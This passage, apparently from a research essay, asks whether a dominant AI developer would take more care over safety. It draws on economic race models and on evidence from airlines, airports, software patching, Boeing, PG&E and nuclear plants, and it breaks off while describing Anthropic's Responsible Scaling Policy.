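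In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. He also tries a version in which each new lab brings its own danger. Rivalry then affects each lab most when there are three, and less as more are added. The total risk still rises up to five labs, the most he considers, because there are more labs.

All these models give a single developer some advantage in safety, but Polborn's exaggerates it. In his formula, a lone developer takes no risk because it is certain to win and so gains nothing from a more powerful technology. A real monopolist can charge more for a more powerful AI system, and the monopolist in the model by Choi and colleagues takes risks to do so. The models provide stronger evidence of added danger from a second competitor than from a tenth.

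### A leader with a close follower

The leading AI developers compete with one another but differ in capability. In a race like the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, a lead lets the developer who holds it give up some capability for safety and still win. Suppose the leader's capability is 10, its rival's is 8, and each unit of safety a developer adds reduces its capability by one unit. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader can add almost 2 units of safety and still win. If its lead were half a unit, it could add almost half a unit of safety.

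In Gan's model, a lead has to be long before it greatly reduces what a lab loses by delaying. If one of three equal labs delays for a month, the expected value of its business falls by 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. The loss is almost the same for a lab that is four months ahead of two equal rivals. It is about 2.1 percent with a one-year lead, and doesn't fall to 0.5 percent until the lead is more than three years. These figures depend on the value Gan assumed for a month's lead, but the best closed models have recently been only about four months ahead of the best open ones.

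In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how a follower's behavior affects the leader. In their model, two firms can each develop at any speed from zero to full, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Once the leader's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the leader pauses, the follower catches up. Then either both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, or the follower keeps racing.

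Which of these can happen depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. A firm's profit grows at rate *a* as its own technology advances and falls at rate *b* as its rival's does. There are two limits:

lower limit = (1 − g) × (a − b)

upper limit = (1 − g) × a

If the danger is below the lower limit, the firms race. Above the upper limit, restraint is a stable choice for both firms and always racing is not. Between the limits, the firms may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do.

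In one of their examples, *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = ½, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. The leader starts with a small lead. If it expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, it races from the start, even though slowing down would lower its expected profit by only 1.5 percent. If it expects the follower to show restraint instead, it slows down.

In this model, a leader that holds back loses its lead, because the follower doesn't slow down until the two are level. The leader is also less willing to pause if its technology is already far ahead of safety knowledge, because it would have to wait longer. A dominant developer that wants to stay dominant could therefore find a pause less attractive than a developer level with its rival would, even if the dominant developer has more to lose from a disaster.

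Faster safety progress lowers both limits, so it makes restraint easier to sustain. In Gan's model, by contrast, safety work encourages labs to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other as the race goes on, while Gan has each lab choose a single level of effort at the start. Safety research might therefore do more good when developers can see and react to what their rivals do.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a leader's firm promise to slow down can persuade its rivals to slow down too, and that this can leave all of them better off. Gan is more pessimistic. In his model, if one of three equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Even a much larger slowdown by one lab achieves far less than a rule that binds all of them.

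Rivals also have to be able to see whether the leader is keeping its promise. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm's new technology stays hidden until release. The longer the delay before release, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices. If the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only when the delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, both firms may hold back however long the delay, because neither wants to risk a disaster to get ahead.

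## Airline profits and accident rates

Economic models of AI races depend on assumed numbers, but researchers can study airlines using real data. US airlines have to disclose their finances, even when privately owned, and federal investigators keep careful records of accidents. Economists have used both sets of data to test one step in the argument for dominance, that a company with more money takes more care.

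### Why profit might buy safety

An airline can make a crash less likely by servicing its planes more often, training its crews better or buying newer aircraft. It pays for these now, but much of the benefit comes later. A profitable airline can pay out of its earnings, but one short of money has to borrow, and lenders may refuse because they can't easily check whether it is using the money well.

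A profitable airline also has more reason to protect its reputation. If it expects to earn $50 million a year for decades, a ruined reputation would cost it far more than it would cost an airline that expects only to break even. Both would save the same amount by skimping on safety.

The temptation to skip maintenance is greatest near bankruptcy, because shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. Suppose an airline owes its lenders $100 million at the end of the year and will have only $95 million, so its shareholders will get nothing. If it skips $10 million of maintenance, it will have $105 million, but there is a 10 percent chance of a crash that costs $200 million. Skipping the maintenance therefore saves $10 million but adds $20 million in crash costs on average. Yet it gives the shareholders a 90 percent chance of keeping $5 million, and if the plane crashes, they get nothing,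 as they would have anyway. If the airline had $295 million and the same debt, its shareholders would lose $10 million on average by skipping the maintenance, because they would bear the full cost of a crash.

Savage also mentions the less callous possibility that managers of a struggling airline hope the savings will keep it alive until business improves. Managers of healthier airlines face temptations too, since they may want to raise the share price, attract a buyer or prove that a merger saved as much as they promised.

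Higher profits could also go with worse safety, because an airline that skimps on maintenance reports a higher profit, at least until something goes wrong. Finding out which effect is larger requires data.

### Rose's study of 35 airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines using data from 1957 to 1986. She counted every accident that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged a plane. The average airline had 1.35 such accidents a year, but only about one fatal accident every six years.

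She measured profitability by *operating margin*, the fraction of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and taxes. Her model has this form:

expected accidents = number of flights × e^(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

If *b* is negative, airlines have fewer accidents after more profitable years. The other factors include the airline's average flight length, its experience, its share of international flights, whether it was based in Alaska, and the year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens, for example through repair costs and lost passengers.

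She estimated *b* at −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was therefore associated with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, this meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 15 percent.

Other factors affected accident rates much more than profits did. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable airlines elsewhere. Accident rates were also falling by about 7 percent a year across the industry, so a big improvement in profits did about as much for safety as one year of general progress. Profits may have a larger effect on fatal accidents. In her 1991 review of the field, Rose estimated that a 5-point rise in margin goes with about 5 percent fewer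 accidents and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones, though the second figure is less certain because fatal accidents are so rare.

Profit and safety might go together only because some airlines have managers who are good at both. To test this, Rose checked whether each airline had fewer accidents than its own average after earning more than its own average. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated in this comparison, so lasting differences in management quality can't explain it. A change in management within an airline still could, since a new chief executive might improve both profits and safety.

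### Small airlines and large ones

Rose then divided the airlines by size. The 15 small ones had fewer than 75,000 flights a year, and the six large ones, including American, Delta and United, had more than 225,000. She also studied *incidents*, hazards that don't cause serious injury or damage, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table shows the approximate change that went with a margin 5 points higher.

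| Airlines | Accidents, main comparison | Accidents, each airline compared with itself | Reported incidents, each airline compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −11% | −14% | −21% |
| Medium | −4% | −9% | −14% |
| Large | About zero | −3% | +4% |

Profit had no clear effect on accidents at large airlines, but the accident data are too imprecise to rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of every size. Incidents were nearly 30 times as common, which allows a more precise comparison. For incidents, the differences in profit's effect between size groups are very unlikely to be due to chance.

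The rise in incidents at profitable large airlines doesn't necessarily mean that they became more dangerous, because a profitable airline that takes safety seriously may report more incidents. Whether something counts as an incident is partly a matter of judgment, and an airline can often leave one unreported without anybody noticing. Rose's figures show that incident reports can be badly misleading. International flights had about 35 percent more accidents than domestic ones but at most 5 percent as many reported incidents, probably in part because the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had less information about what happened abroad.

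The results for small and medium airlines are harder to explain by underreporting. If struggling airlines hide more of their incidents, they should look safer than they are. But they still reported more incidents than profitable airlines, so the true effect of low profits on incidents may be even larger than Rose estimated.

Rose suggested several reasons why profit might affect safety less at a large airline. It can borrow more easily in a bad year, outsiders can judge its safety better because it has so many flights, and the FAA may inspect it more closely. If the inspections are the main reason, a large company in an industry without a strict regulator might respond to losses much as a small airline does.

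Size, measured by number of flights, made no clear difference on its own. Among airlines that were just breaking even, large ones had about 11 percent more accidents per flight than medium ones, and small ones about 6 percent more. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Number of flights isn't the same as market share, but if dominant airlines were much safer, the largest airlines here would probably have had lower accident rates.

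### Conflicting results

Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) examined 11 major US airlines in the 1960s. More profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but Rose notes that the relationship was not statistically significant. Golbe had at most 88 annual records, while Rose had 726, so Golbe would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Rose found. She also studied only the largest airlines, where profit seems to matter least. William Evans found an effect almost identical to Rose's in a larger sample of about 100 airlines from 1970 to 1987.

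Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used data from after deregulation in 1978 and also found that more profitable airlines were safer, especially among small regional airlines. Savage adds that their sample covered 12 major and 18 regional airlines from 1980 to 2002, and that the effect was not statistically significant for the major airlines.

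Dionne and colleagues found a different pattern in a study of 120 Canadian airlines between 1976 and 1987. Savage reports that small airlines with higher margins had more accidents, while those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. One explanation is that some small airlines had high margins because they neglected maintenance. The study also supports the worry about bankruptcy, since airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety records. A company's margin may therefore be a worse guide to its safety than how close it is to failing.

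Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, thinks economists were wrong to look for a straight-line relationship between airlines' profits and accidents. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which the airline missed or beat its target. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents and found the same pattern.

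Madsen started from the "behavioral theory of the firm," according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). In this theory, managers care about whether they reach a goal as well as how much they earn. A manager who is just short of the target can reach it with a small saving, so he is strongly tempted to postpone some maintenance. The same saving wouldn't change the outcome for an airline far above or below the target. Madsen thinks people take risks to reach a goal without noticing, rather than deliberately cutting safety.

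If Madsen is right, the earlier studies could disagree because each fitted a straight line to a hump-shaped relationship. Accidents would appear to fall as profit rose in a sample where most airlines were above their targets, and to rise with profit where most were below. His result is hard to reconcile with the bankruptcy argument, which predicts that airlines far below their targets are the most dangerous, but both could be true because some airlines may miss a target badly without being close to bankruptcy.

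Madsen's result also weakens the case for dominance, because he compared each airline's profits with its own recent profits. Market power can raise a company's profits permanently, but the company will come to expect the higher profits. If it earns a 20 percent margin every year, its managers may cut corners to avoid reporting 19 percent.

### After the airline mergers

Several of the largest US airlines merged after the 2008 financial crisis, so the years since then should be a good period for testing whether dominance makes airlines safer.

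The most direct attempt is a student project at the University of Essex, *Are Unprofitable Airlines More Likely to Be Unsafe?* (2023), which applied Rose's method to 40 airlines from 2010 to 2019. Profit had no significant effect overall, but small and medium airlines had fewer accidents after profitable years, while large ones had more. The project suggests that large airlines put profits ahead of safety once they had less competition. That would count against the argument for dominance, but the evidence is weak. The result for large airlines is barely distinguishable from chance. The model also implies that large airlines had more than six times the accident rate of small ones, a gap so implausible that the model may not have adjusted properly for the number of flights.

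*Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) uses monthly data on the whole US industry from 1990 to 2014. Three months after a 10 percent rise in fuel prices, there were 8 to 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents, or almost one more every two months. Accidents and serious incidents also became more common after interest rates rose. Poor management can't explain the link with fuel prices, because a badly managed airline can't cause them to rise. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules after fuel prices went up, which suggests that managers were cutting costs. However, the link between fuel prices and accidents was statistically significant only when Stamolampros included a three-month delay, so it could be due to chance.

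He also measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. Two airlines with half the market each give an index of 0.5, and ten equal airlines give 0.1. Accidents were less common when concentration rose, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. It also concerns month-to-month changes, so we can learn little from it about a company that has been dominant for years.

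Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, provides the best support for the argument for dominance. He compared passenger injuries in airline accidents with the industry's level of competition from 1995 to 2018, and found that safety was better when there was less competition. He suggests that airlines spend some of their extra profits on safety. But the number of injuries depends on how severe accidents are as well as how well airlines prevent them. Better technology also made planes much safer over those years, and it is difficult to separate this from the effect of mergers.

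GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026), from the office that audits the US government for Congress, reports that after mergers, fares generally rose and service got worse on routes that lost a competitor, at least in the short run. Airlines may treat safety differently from punctuality, but an airline with more market power doesn't spend its extra profits on every kind of quality.

Competition can also bring in airlines with little experience. Rose's review describes 19 jet airlines that started after 1978. From 1979 to 1986, their passengers' risk of death was 1 in 870,000 per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. The newcomers had only three fatal accidents between them, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Savage reports that other research found a noticeable safety problem with the newcomers of the early 1990s, but not with those of the early 1980s. This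 is a reason to watch new companies closely, though an established company can have experience without a dominant share.

### What carries over to AI

The airline studies are mostly about profit rather than market share. Even if a larger share raised profits, the safety benefit could be small. An airline with 300,000 flights a year and 3.42 accidents per million flights has about one accident a year. If a merger raised its margin by 5 points, and the higher margin cut accidents by 5 percent, the merger would prevent about one accident every 20 years. An airline that size is also in Rose's large group, where she found no clear effect of profit on accidents.

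Profit could affect safety more in AI than in aviation because airlines can't legally cut safety below the FAA's minimum. Rose points out that market incentives alone determine an airline's safety only if it would exceed that minimum anyway. American AI developers have no comparable regulator, so a developer under financial pressure has more room to cut safety. Madsen considers airlines a conservative test because of the legal minimum, and expects the pattern he found to appear in other dangerous industries such as nuclear power and mining.

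However, profit helps only if a company wants to spend it on safety. Airlines have reason to, because most victims of a crash are the airline's own passengers and crew, and the airline usually loses an expensive plane. The worst AI accidents would mostly harm outsiders, so the airline evidence is a better guide to how developers will protect their customers than to how they will protect everyone else.

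It would be hard to repeat Rose's study with AI developers. She had nearly 1,000 accidents over 30 years and could barely detect an effect. There are only a few leading AI developers, most are young, and none has caused a catastrophe. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but many of these become public only because a developer discloses them. A developer that spends more on monitoring will also find more incidents, so it could look more dangerous than a careless rival. Rose assumed that fatal and nonfatal accidents have the same causes. This is reasonable for planes, but an AI model that makes few everyday mistakes may be no less likely to cause a catastrophe.

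AI developers can also have very large revenues without profits. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's operating margin was about −109 percent and Anthropic's was about −3 percent. An airline with OpenAI's margin would soon run out of money, but investors expect AI developers to lose money while they grow. Anthropic's share sale succeeded even though the company had just made a loss. For now, the company's ability to pay for safety work depends more on investors' confidence than on its margin.

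That confidence could disappear quickly. Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its cash, so if investors stopped supplying money, even the developer with the most revenue could become like the airline that skips maintenance because its shareholders have nothing left to lose. A sudden rise in interest rates could put the same pressure on several developers at once, much as a rise in fuel prices strains many airlines. Comparing each developer's safety work before and after such a shock would be a better test of whether money improves safety than comparing profitable developers with unprofitable ones.

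## Market power and safety in airports, software, aircraft and electricity

The argument for dominance assumes that a company takes more care to prevent harm when more of that harm falls on the company itself. Economists can test this at airports, where they can measure delays and each airline's share of the flights. When a runway is busy, each extra flight makes the others wait, so the larger an airline's share of the flights, the more of the delay it causes falls on its own planes.

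### The cost of one more flight

In *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, Brueckner (2002) worked out that a monopoly airline takes into account all the delay from an extra flight, while competing airlines count only the delay to their own flights.

Suppose airlines have scheduled 50 flights in a busy hour, and one more would delay each of them by a minute. A minute's delay costs the airline and its passengers about $100 per flight, close to an estimate cited in Rupp's *Do Carriers Internalize Congestion Costs?* (2007). The extra flight would earn $2,500 but cause $5,000 of delay, so society is better off without it. An airline with 5 of the 50 flights would count only $500 of the delay and add the flight, while an airline with 40 would count $4,000 and decide against it.

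The airline takes its passengers' lost time into account, as well as its own fuel and wages, because people pay less for a flight they expect to be late. Delay therefore works like the industry-wide loss *R* in the captured fraction, since each company bears it in proportion to its share and hardly any of it falls on outsiders.

An airport could correct the problem by charging each airline for the delay it causes others. In the example, the small airline would pay $4,500 for the extra flight and the dominant one $1,000. Brueckner, in his lecture *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, calls charging bigger airlines less "a political non-starter."

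A dominant airline can also gain by scheduling fewer flights, because it can charge more when seats are scarce. Brueckner notes that the harm from this can outweigh the congestion problem, in which case the airport should pay the airline to fly more instead of charging it for congestion. Short delays at an airport dominated by one airline could therefore mean that the airline is offering too few flights and charging passengers too much.

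### When rivals fill the gap

Daniel (1995), in *Congestion Pricing and Capacity of Large Hub Airports*, tested whether a dominant airline takes its own delays into account, using data from Minneapolis-St. Paul, where Northwest had most of the flights. He concluded that it probably didn't, because smaller airlines would replace any flights it cut. The dominant airline's saving from leaving out a flight is:

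delay cost avoided = its other flights × delay cost per flight × (1 − fraction that rivals replace)

With 40 other flights and a delay cost of $100 each, the airline saves $4,000 by not scheduling the flight if nobody replaces it. If rivals replace half of it on average, the airline saves $2,000, which is less than the $2,500 the flight would earn, so it schedules the flight. If they replace all of it, the airline saves nothing.

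*Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* (Brueckner and Van Dender, 2007) works out when each case applies. If the dominant airline cuts flights, a single rival that cares about delays to its own flights replaces between half and all of them. Many tiny rivals replace all of them, because they keep adding flights until the delays make another one unprofitable. But if passengers don't regard the airlines as interchangeable, rivals replace only some of the flights, and the dominant airline has some reason to limit its own.

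The FAA removed its cap on flights at Chicago O'Hare in 2002, and delays later grew. From 2004 it tried to get the two biggest airlines there, United and American, to cut flights voluntarily, but new entrants undermined the cuts, and the FAA brought back the cap in 2006 (Molnar 2013, *Congesting the commons*). If a dominant AI developer delayed a release, smaller developers could undermine the delay in the same way by releasing similar models in the meantime.

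### What the delay records show

Mayer and Sinai (2003), in *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*, used records of 66 million American flights between 1988 and 2000. For each flight they measured *excess travel time*, which is how much longer it took than the fastest trip on that route in the same month. This averaged about 30 minutes. They measured an airport's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which equals 1 when one airline has every flight. The average was 0.40.

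Delays were shorter at more concentrated airports. In a comparison of different airports, going from average concentration to a single airline cut excess travel time by about 4 minutes. The reduction was only 1.1 to 1.6 minutes in a comparison of each airport with itself over time that separated out hub airlines' flights.

A hub airline flies passengers from many cities into one airport and then on to other cities. If it already serves 50 cities, adding one more creates 100 new connecting routes, counting both directions. The airline schedules its flights close together so that passengers have short waits between them, and this causes queues. Departing flights of the largest hub airlines took 5.6 minutes longer than other airlines' flights from the same airport. Some of the airports most dominated by one airline, such as Atlanta and Detroit, therefore had some of the worst delays.

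Mayer and Sinai thought many of these delays were worthwhile because passengers value the connections, so even a company that bears all the losses from a problem may choose to allow a lot of it.

Rupp studied about half a million flights from 1995 to 2004 and found that the result depends on how one measures delay. Excess travel time was again shorter at concentrated airports, but flights there left and arrived later than scheduled. The two measures can differ a lot. In July 2003, the 8 a.m. flights from Boston to New York's LaGuardia took 34 minutes longer than the month's fastest flight, but only a minute longer than scheduled, because the airlines had allowed for the queue. If flights from concentrated airports take less time but run later, airlines there must be leaving less slack in their timetables.

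In the version published two years later, Rupp (2009) concluded that airlines were not internalizing congestion. Excess travel time seems a better test of this than lateness, which matters to passengers but which an airline can reduce by scheduling more time for each flight.

*(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?* (Daniel and Harback, 2008) examines takeoff and landing times at 27 large airports. An airline that took into account the delays its flights cause one another should spread them out. The dominant airlines mostly bunched their flights too tightly for that, so Daniel and Harback largely rejected the idea that they internalize these delays. Molnar objects to the method because it assumes that all departures in a given period have the same ideal time. A hub airline that bunches its flights so that passengers can connect would then appear to ignore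 congestion.

Ater (2010), in *Internalization of Congestion at U.S. Hub Airports*, avoided part of this problem by comparing busy periods with each other at 16 hubs in October 2000. Airlines with a larger share of the flights in a busy period spread them over a longer time. A typical increase in concentration went with arrival periods 7.7 minutes longer and departure periods 5.6 minutes longer, which saved each arriving flight about 45 seconds and each departing flight about 24 seconds.

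Molnar's own, more worrying explanation is that hub airlines deliberately make the best times unattractive to competitors. At airports where they had no hub, airlines avoided the times of day when bad weather made an extra flight likely to lengthen the queue, but at their hubs they added flights at those times. At Newark in June 2007, airlines scheduled an average of 62 departures between 8 and 9 a.m., but only 43 left within the hour. Continental operated 79 percent of the scheduled flights. If Molnar is right, a dominant company may sometimes make a shared problem worse because the problem hurts its rivals more.

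The type of company may matter as well. *Can airfares tell?* (2018) inferred from ticket prices that full-service airlines internalize congestion but low-cost airlines don't.

The evidence is mixed, but dominant airlines probably take into account some of the delays they cause themselves. The effect is small, even though delays are easy to respond to because they happen every day, can be measured, and cost the airline money immediately. An AI developer has much less information about the chance of a catastrophe, so bearing a larger share of the loss could change its behavior even less.

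### Security holes in software

Software companies regularly discover flaws that attackers could use. Fixing a flaw quickly costs the company money but mostly protects its customers, so the time a company takes to release a fix, or patch, is a rough measure of its safety work.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang, 2010) examines flaws shared by several companies' products. Companies released patches sooner when more of their direct competitors had the same flaw, and also when more companies selling unrelated products had it. Competition for customers can't explain the second effect. A likelier reason is that once any company releases a patch, attackers can study it and use the flaw against everyone who hasn't fixed it.

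Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, got a different result for web browsers. Browser makers patched flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, although the effect was weaker for very dominant companies. Browsers are free, and their makers earn money mainly by sending people to search engines and advertisements, so a company with more users earns more from keeping them safe.

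These results could both be true, because Arora and his co-authors counted the companies affected by each flaw, while Jo measured how concentrated one market was. A few large browser makers may patch faster than many small ones would, and each may still hurry because its competitors are watching. Researchers at Google, for example, look for flaws in competitors' software and generally publish them after 90 days if the competitor hasn't released a fix. A monopolist would be large enough to benefit from patching but would have no competitor to publicize its unfixed flaws.

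Patching also concerns flaws that somebody has already found. A company can fix these quickly and still do too little to prevent new ones.

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published its findings in 2024 as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

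The hackers had got hold of a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used to confirm who was signing in. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after a mistake caused a large outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. A second flaw let the key, which was meant for personal accounts, open government ones. Microsoft never established how the hackers obtained it. The company published a probable explanation in September 2023, realized in November that it had no evidence for part of it, and didn't correct the explanation until March 2024.

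The board called the intrusion preventable and said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. So Microsoft could have had better security at a reasonable cost.

Market power probably reduced Microsoft's penalty for the breach. A government department can't easily move its email, documents and sign-in system to another company, and Microsoft's total revenue rose by 16 percent in the year to June 2024. Microsoft also charged extra for the detailed records that let the State Department detect the hackers, though it later gave them to more customers for free. Public criticism had some effect. In May 2024 Microsoft told its staff to put security above new features and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

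The review covers one company and wasn't designed to test the effect of market share. But Microsoft didn't replace an old key, even though it had plenty to lose and could afford to replace it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time even though the plane had two.

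Competition with Airbus encouraged Boeing to hurry. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320 in 2010, while Boeing was still considering a new design. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing decided within weeks to put new engines on the old 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. It persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so many pilots didn't know the software existed until after the first crash.

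The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying that the plane was safe, partly because the people who understand a new plane best usually work for its manufacturer. But those employees depended on Boeing for their careers. A House transportation committee investigation (2020) found that some of them had known about problems and failed to tell the FAA.

Boeing's direct costs were roughly $20 billion, mainly from compensating airlines and from slowing and then stopping production. In 2021 it settled with the Justice Department for $2.5 billion, of which $500 million was for the victims' families. At $10 million per life, the 346 deaths represent a loss of about $3.5 billion. Boeing's costs were therefore several times that amount, before counting the customers it lost to Airbus.

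Boeing would clearly have gained by designing MCAS properly, so a low captured fraction can't explain the failure. Boeing's managers and the FAA both seem to have badly underestimated the danger. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A company that doesn't believe an accident will happen won't spend much to prevent it, whatever share of the losses it would bear.

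The Boeing case offers some support for the view that dominance helps safety, because Boeing would have had more time without a close competitor. But it might also have kept selling the old 737 and never designed a better plane.

### PG&E and California's wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California, most of whom can't choose another company's power lines. Under the state's constitution, courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility was careful. So PG&E had no competitor to race and was liable for a large share of the harm it caused.

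In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower. The live wire it had been holding started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, including most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting to owe more than $30 billion for this and earlier fires. It settled the claims for $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion for people who had lost homes or relatives. Half of that $13.5 billion was in PG&E shares, and victims received only about 70 percent of what they were owed. Even as a monopoly with millions of customers, PG&E was partly judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay all the damages it owed.

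Another PG&E failure killed eight people in 2010, when one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno. A jury convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety laws. When its five years of probation ended in 2022, Judge William Alsup counted at least 31 wildfires that the company had started in that time, and 113 deaths from them.

Customers couldn't punish PG&E by leaving. Regulators set its prices in advance, based partly on what it expected to spend, so it could often keep the savings if it put off maintenance. It might also have hoped to recover the cost of fires by charging customers more. That became less likely in 2017, when the regulator refused to let a utility in San Diego charge its customers $379 million for fires a decade earlier. But a year wasn't long enough for PG&E to replace equipment it had neglected for decades.

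After the bankruptcy, PG&E took much more care to prevent fires. In October 2019 it turned off the power to more than 2 million people during dry, windy weather. In 2021 it began adjusting its lines to switch off almost instantly when something touched them. By the company's own figures, those lines started 68 percent fewer fires in high-risk areas in 2022 than in an average year from 2018 to 2020. Weather also affects the number of fires, but such a large fall is hard to explain by luck.

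PG&E could probably have used faster switches before the Camp Fire, but the prospect of liability was not enough to make it do so. It took a bill of $25.5 billion. Waiting for an accident to show that more safety work is needed is a poor approach if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

The blackouts also show the opposite problem. PG&E pays for fires but bears little of the cost when a blackout spoils food in shops or stops medical equipment from working. It may therefore cut power too often, like the overcautious monopolist in the model by Choi and colleagues. If it had competitors, customers could at least switch to one with fewer blackouts.

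### Nuclear plants under new owners

PG&E and Boeing are famous because their failures killed so many people. We can't use them to estimate how often powerful companies have disasters, because that also requires counting the powerful companies that had none. Suppose 2 of 100 dominant companies and 20 of 1,000 smaller ones have a serious accident. The rate is 2 percent for both groups, but dominance will look dangerous if people remember only the accidents at dominant companies. Choosing only dominant companies with good records would make dominance look safer than it is.

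Hausman (2014) avoided this problem in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by studying American reactors whether or not anything had gone wrong at them. In the late 1990s many states stopped guaranteeing utilities a return on their power plants. Utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some people feared the new owners would cut corners, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

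She compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that weren't. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious penalties from the regulator. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

A likely reason is that the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped unexpectedly, while a traditional utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers. Avoiding small faults therefore became more profitable, and many precautions against them also make a serious accident less likely.

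The industry became more concentrated at the same time. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that the three largest companies came to own more than a third of US nuclear capacity. The sales and mergers together were associated with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance. The best argument for size here is that an owner with many reactors can use what it learns at one to improve the others. But most sales both exposed a reactor to market prices and gave it a larger owner, so it is hard to tell which change improved performance.

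The new owners also had little power over electricity prices, since they competed with coal and gas plants. They still had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own inspectors at INPO. None of the plants had a meltdown, so the study can't show whether the sales changed the chance of one.

### Who was harmed, and who could leave

| Case | Who bore most of the harm | Was the cause traced? | Was a rival close? |
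|---|---|---|---|
| Airport delays | Airlines and their passengers | Usually | At many airports |
| Microsoft's email service | Customers | Only partly | Yes, but switching was hard |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew of the airlines that bought it | Yes | Yes, but its planes were sold out for years |
| PG&E's fires | Local residents, mostly also customers | Yes | No |
| Nuclear plants | Mainly owners and workers so far; neighbors in a meltdown | Usually | Yes, other power producers |

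In one of the two deadliest cases, Boeing rushed because of a competitor, which supports the view that rivalry makes companies less careful. In the other, PG&E neglected its equipment even though it had no competitor, so removing rivals may not make companies careful.

In both cases investigators found the cause and the company paid tens of billions of dollars. Having that much to lose hadn't made either company careful enough. The more encouraging results, from hub airports and nuclear plants, concern delays and shutdowns that happen often enough for managers to notice what they cost. Companies seem to respond much more reliably to these frequent problems than to a disaster they have never had.

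AI developers have close competitors, as Boeing did, but the cause of an AI accident could be harder to find than a worn hook or a faulty sensor.

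## What leading AI developers have done when safety was costly

Leading AI developers held back training or releases for safety reasons several times in 2026. Market share doesn't explain these decisions well, since OpenAI announced most of them while it had less revenue than Anthropic and was losing billions of dollars. A technical lead may matter more, because Anthropic promised to delay a dangerous model only if it had such a lead.

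### When Anthropic would have to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for preventing catastrophes. The rules required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the rules "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures.

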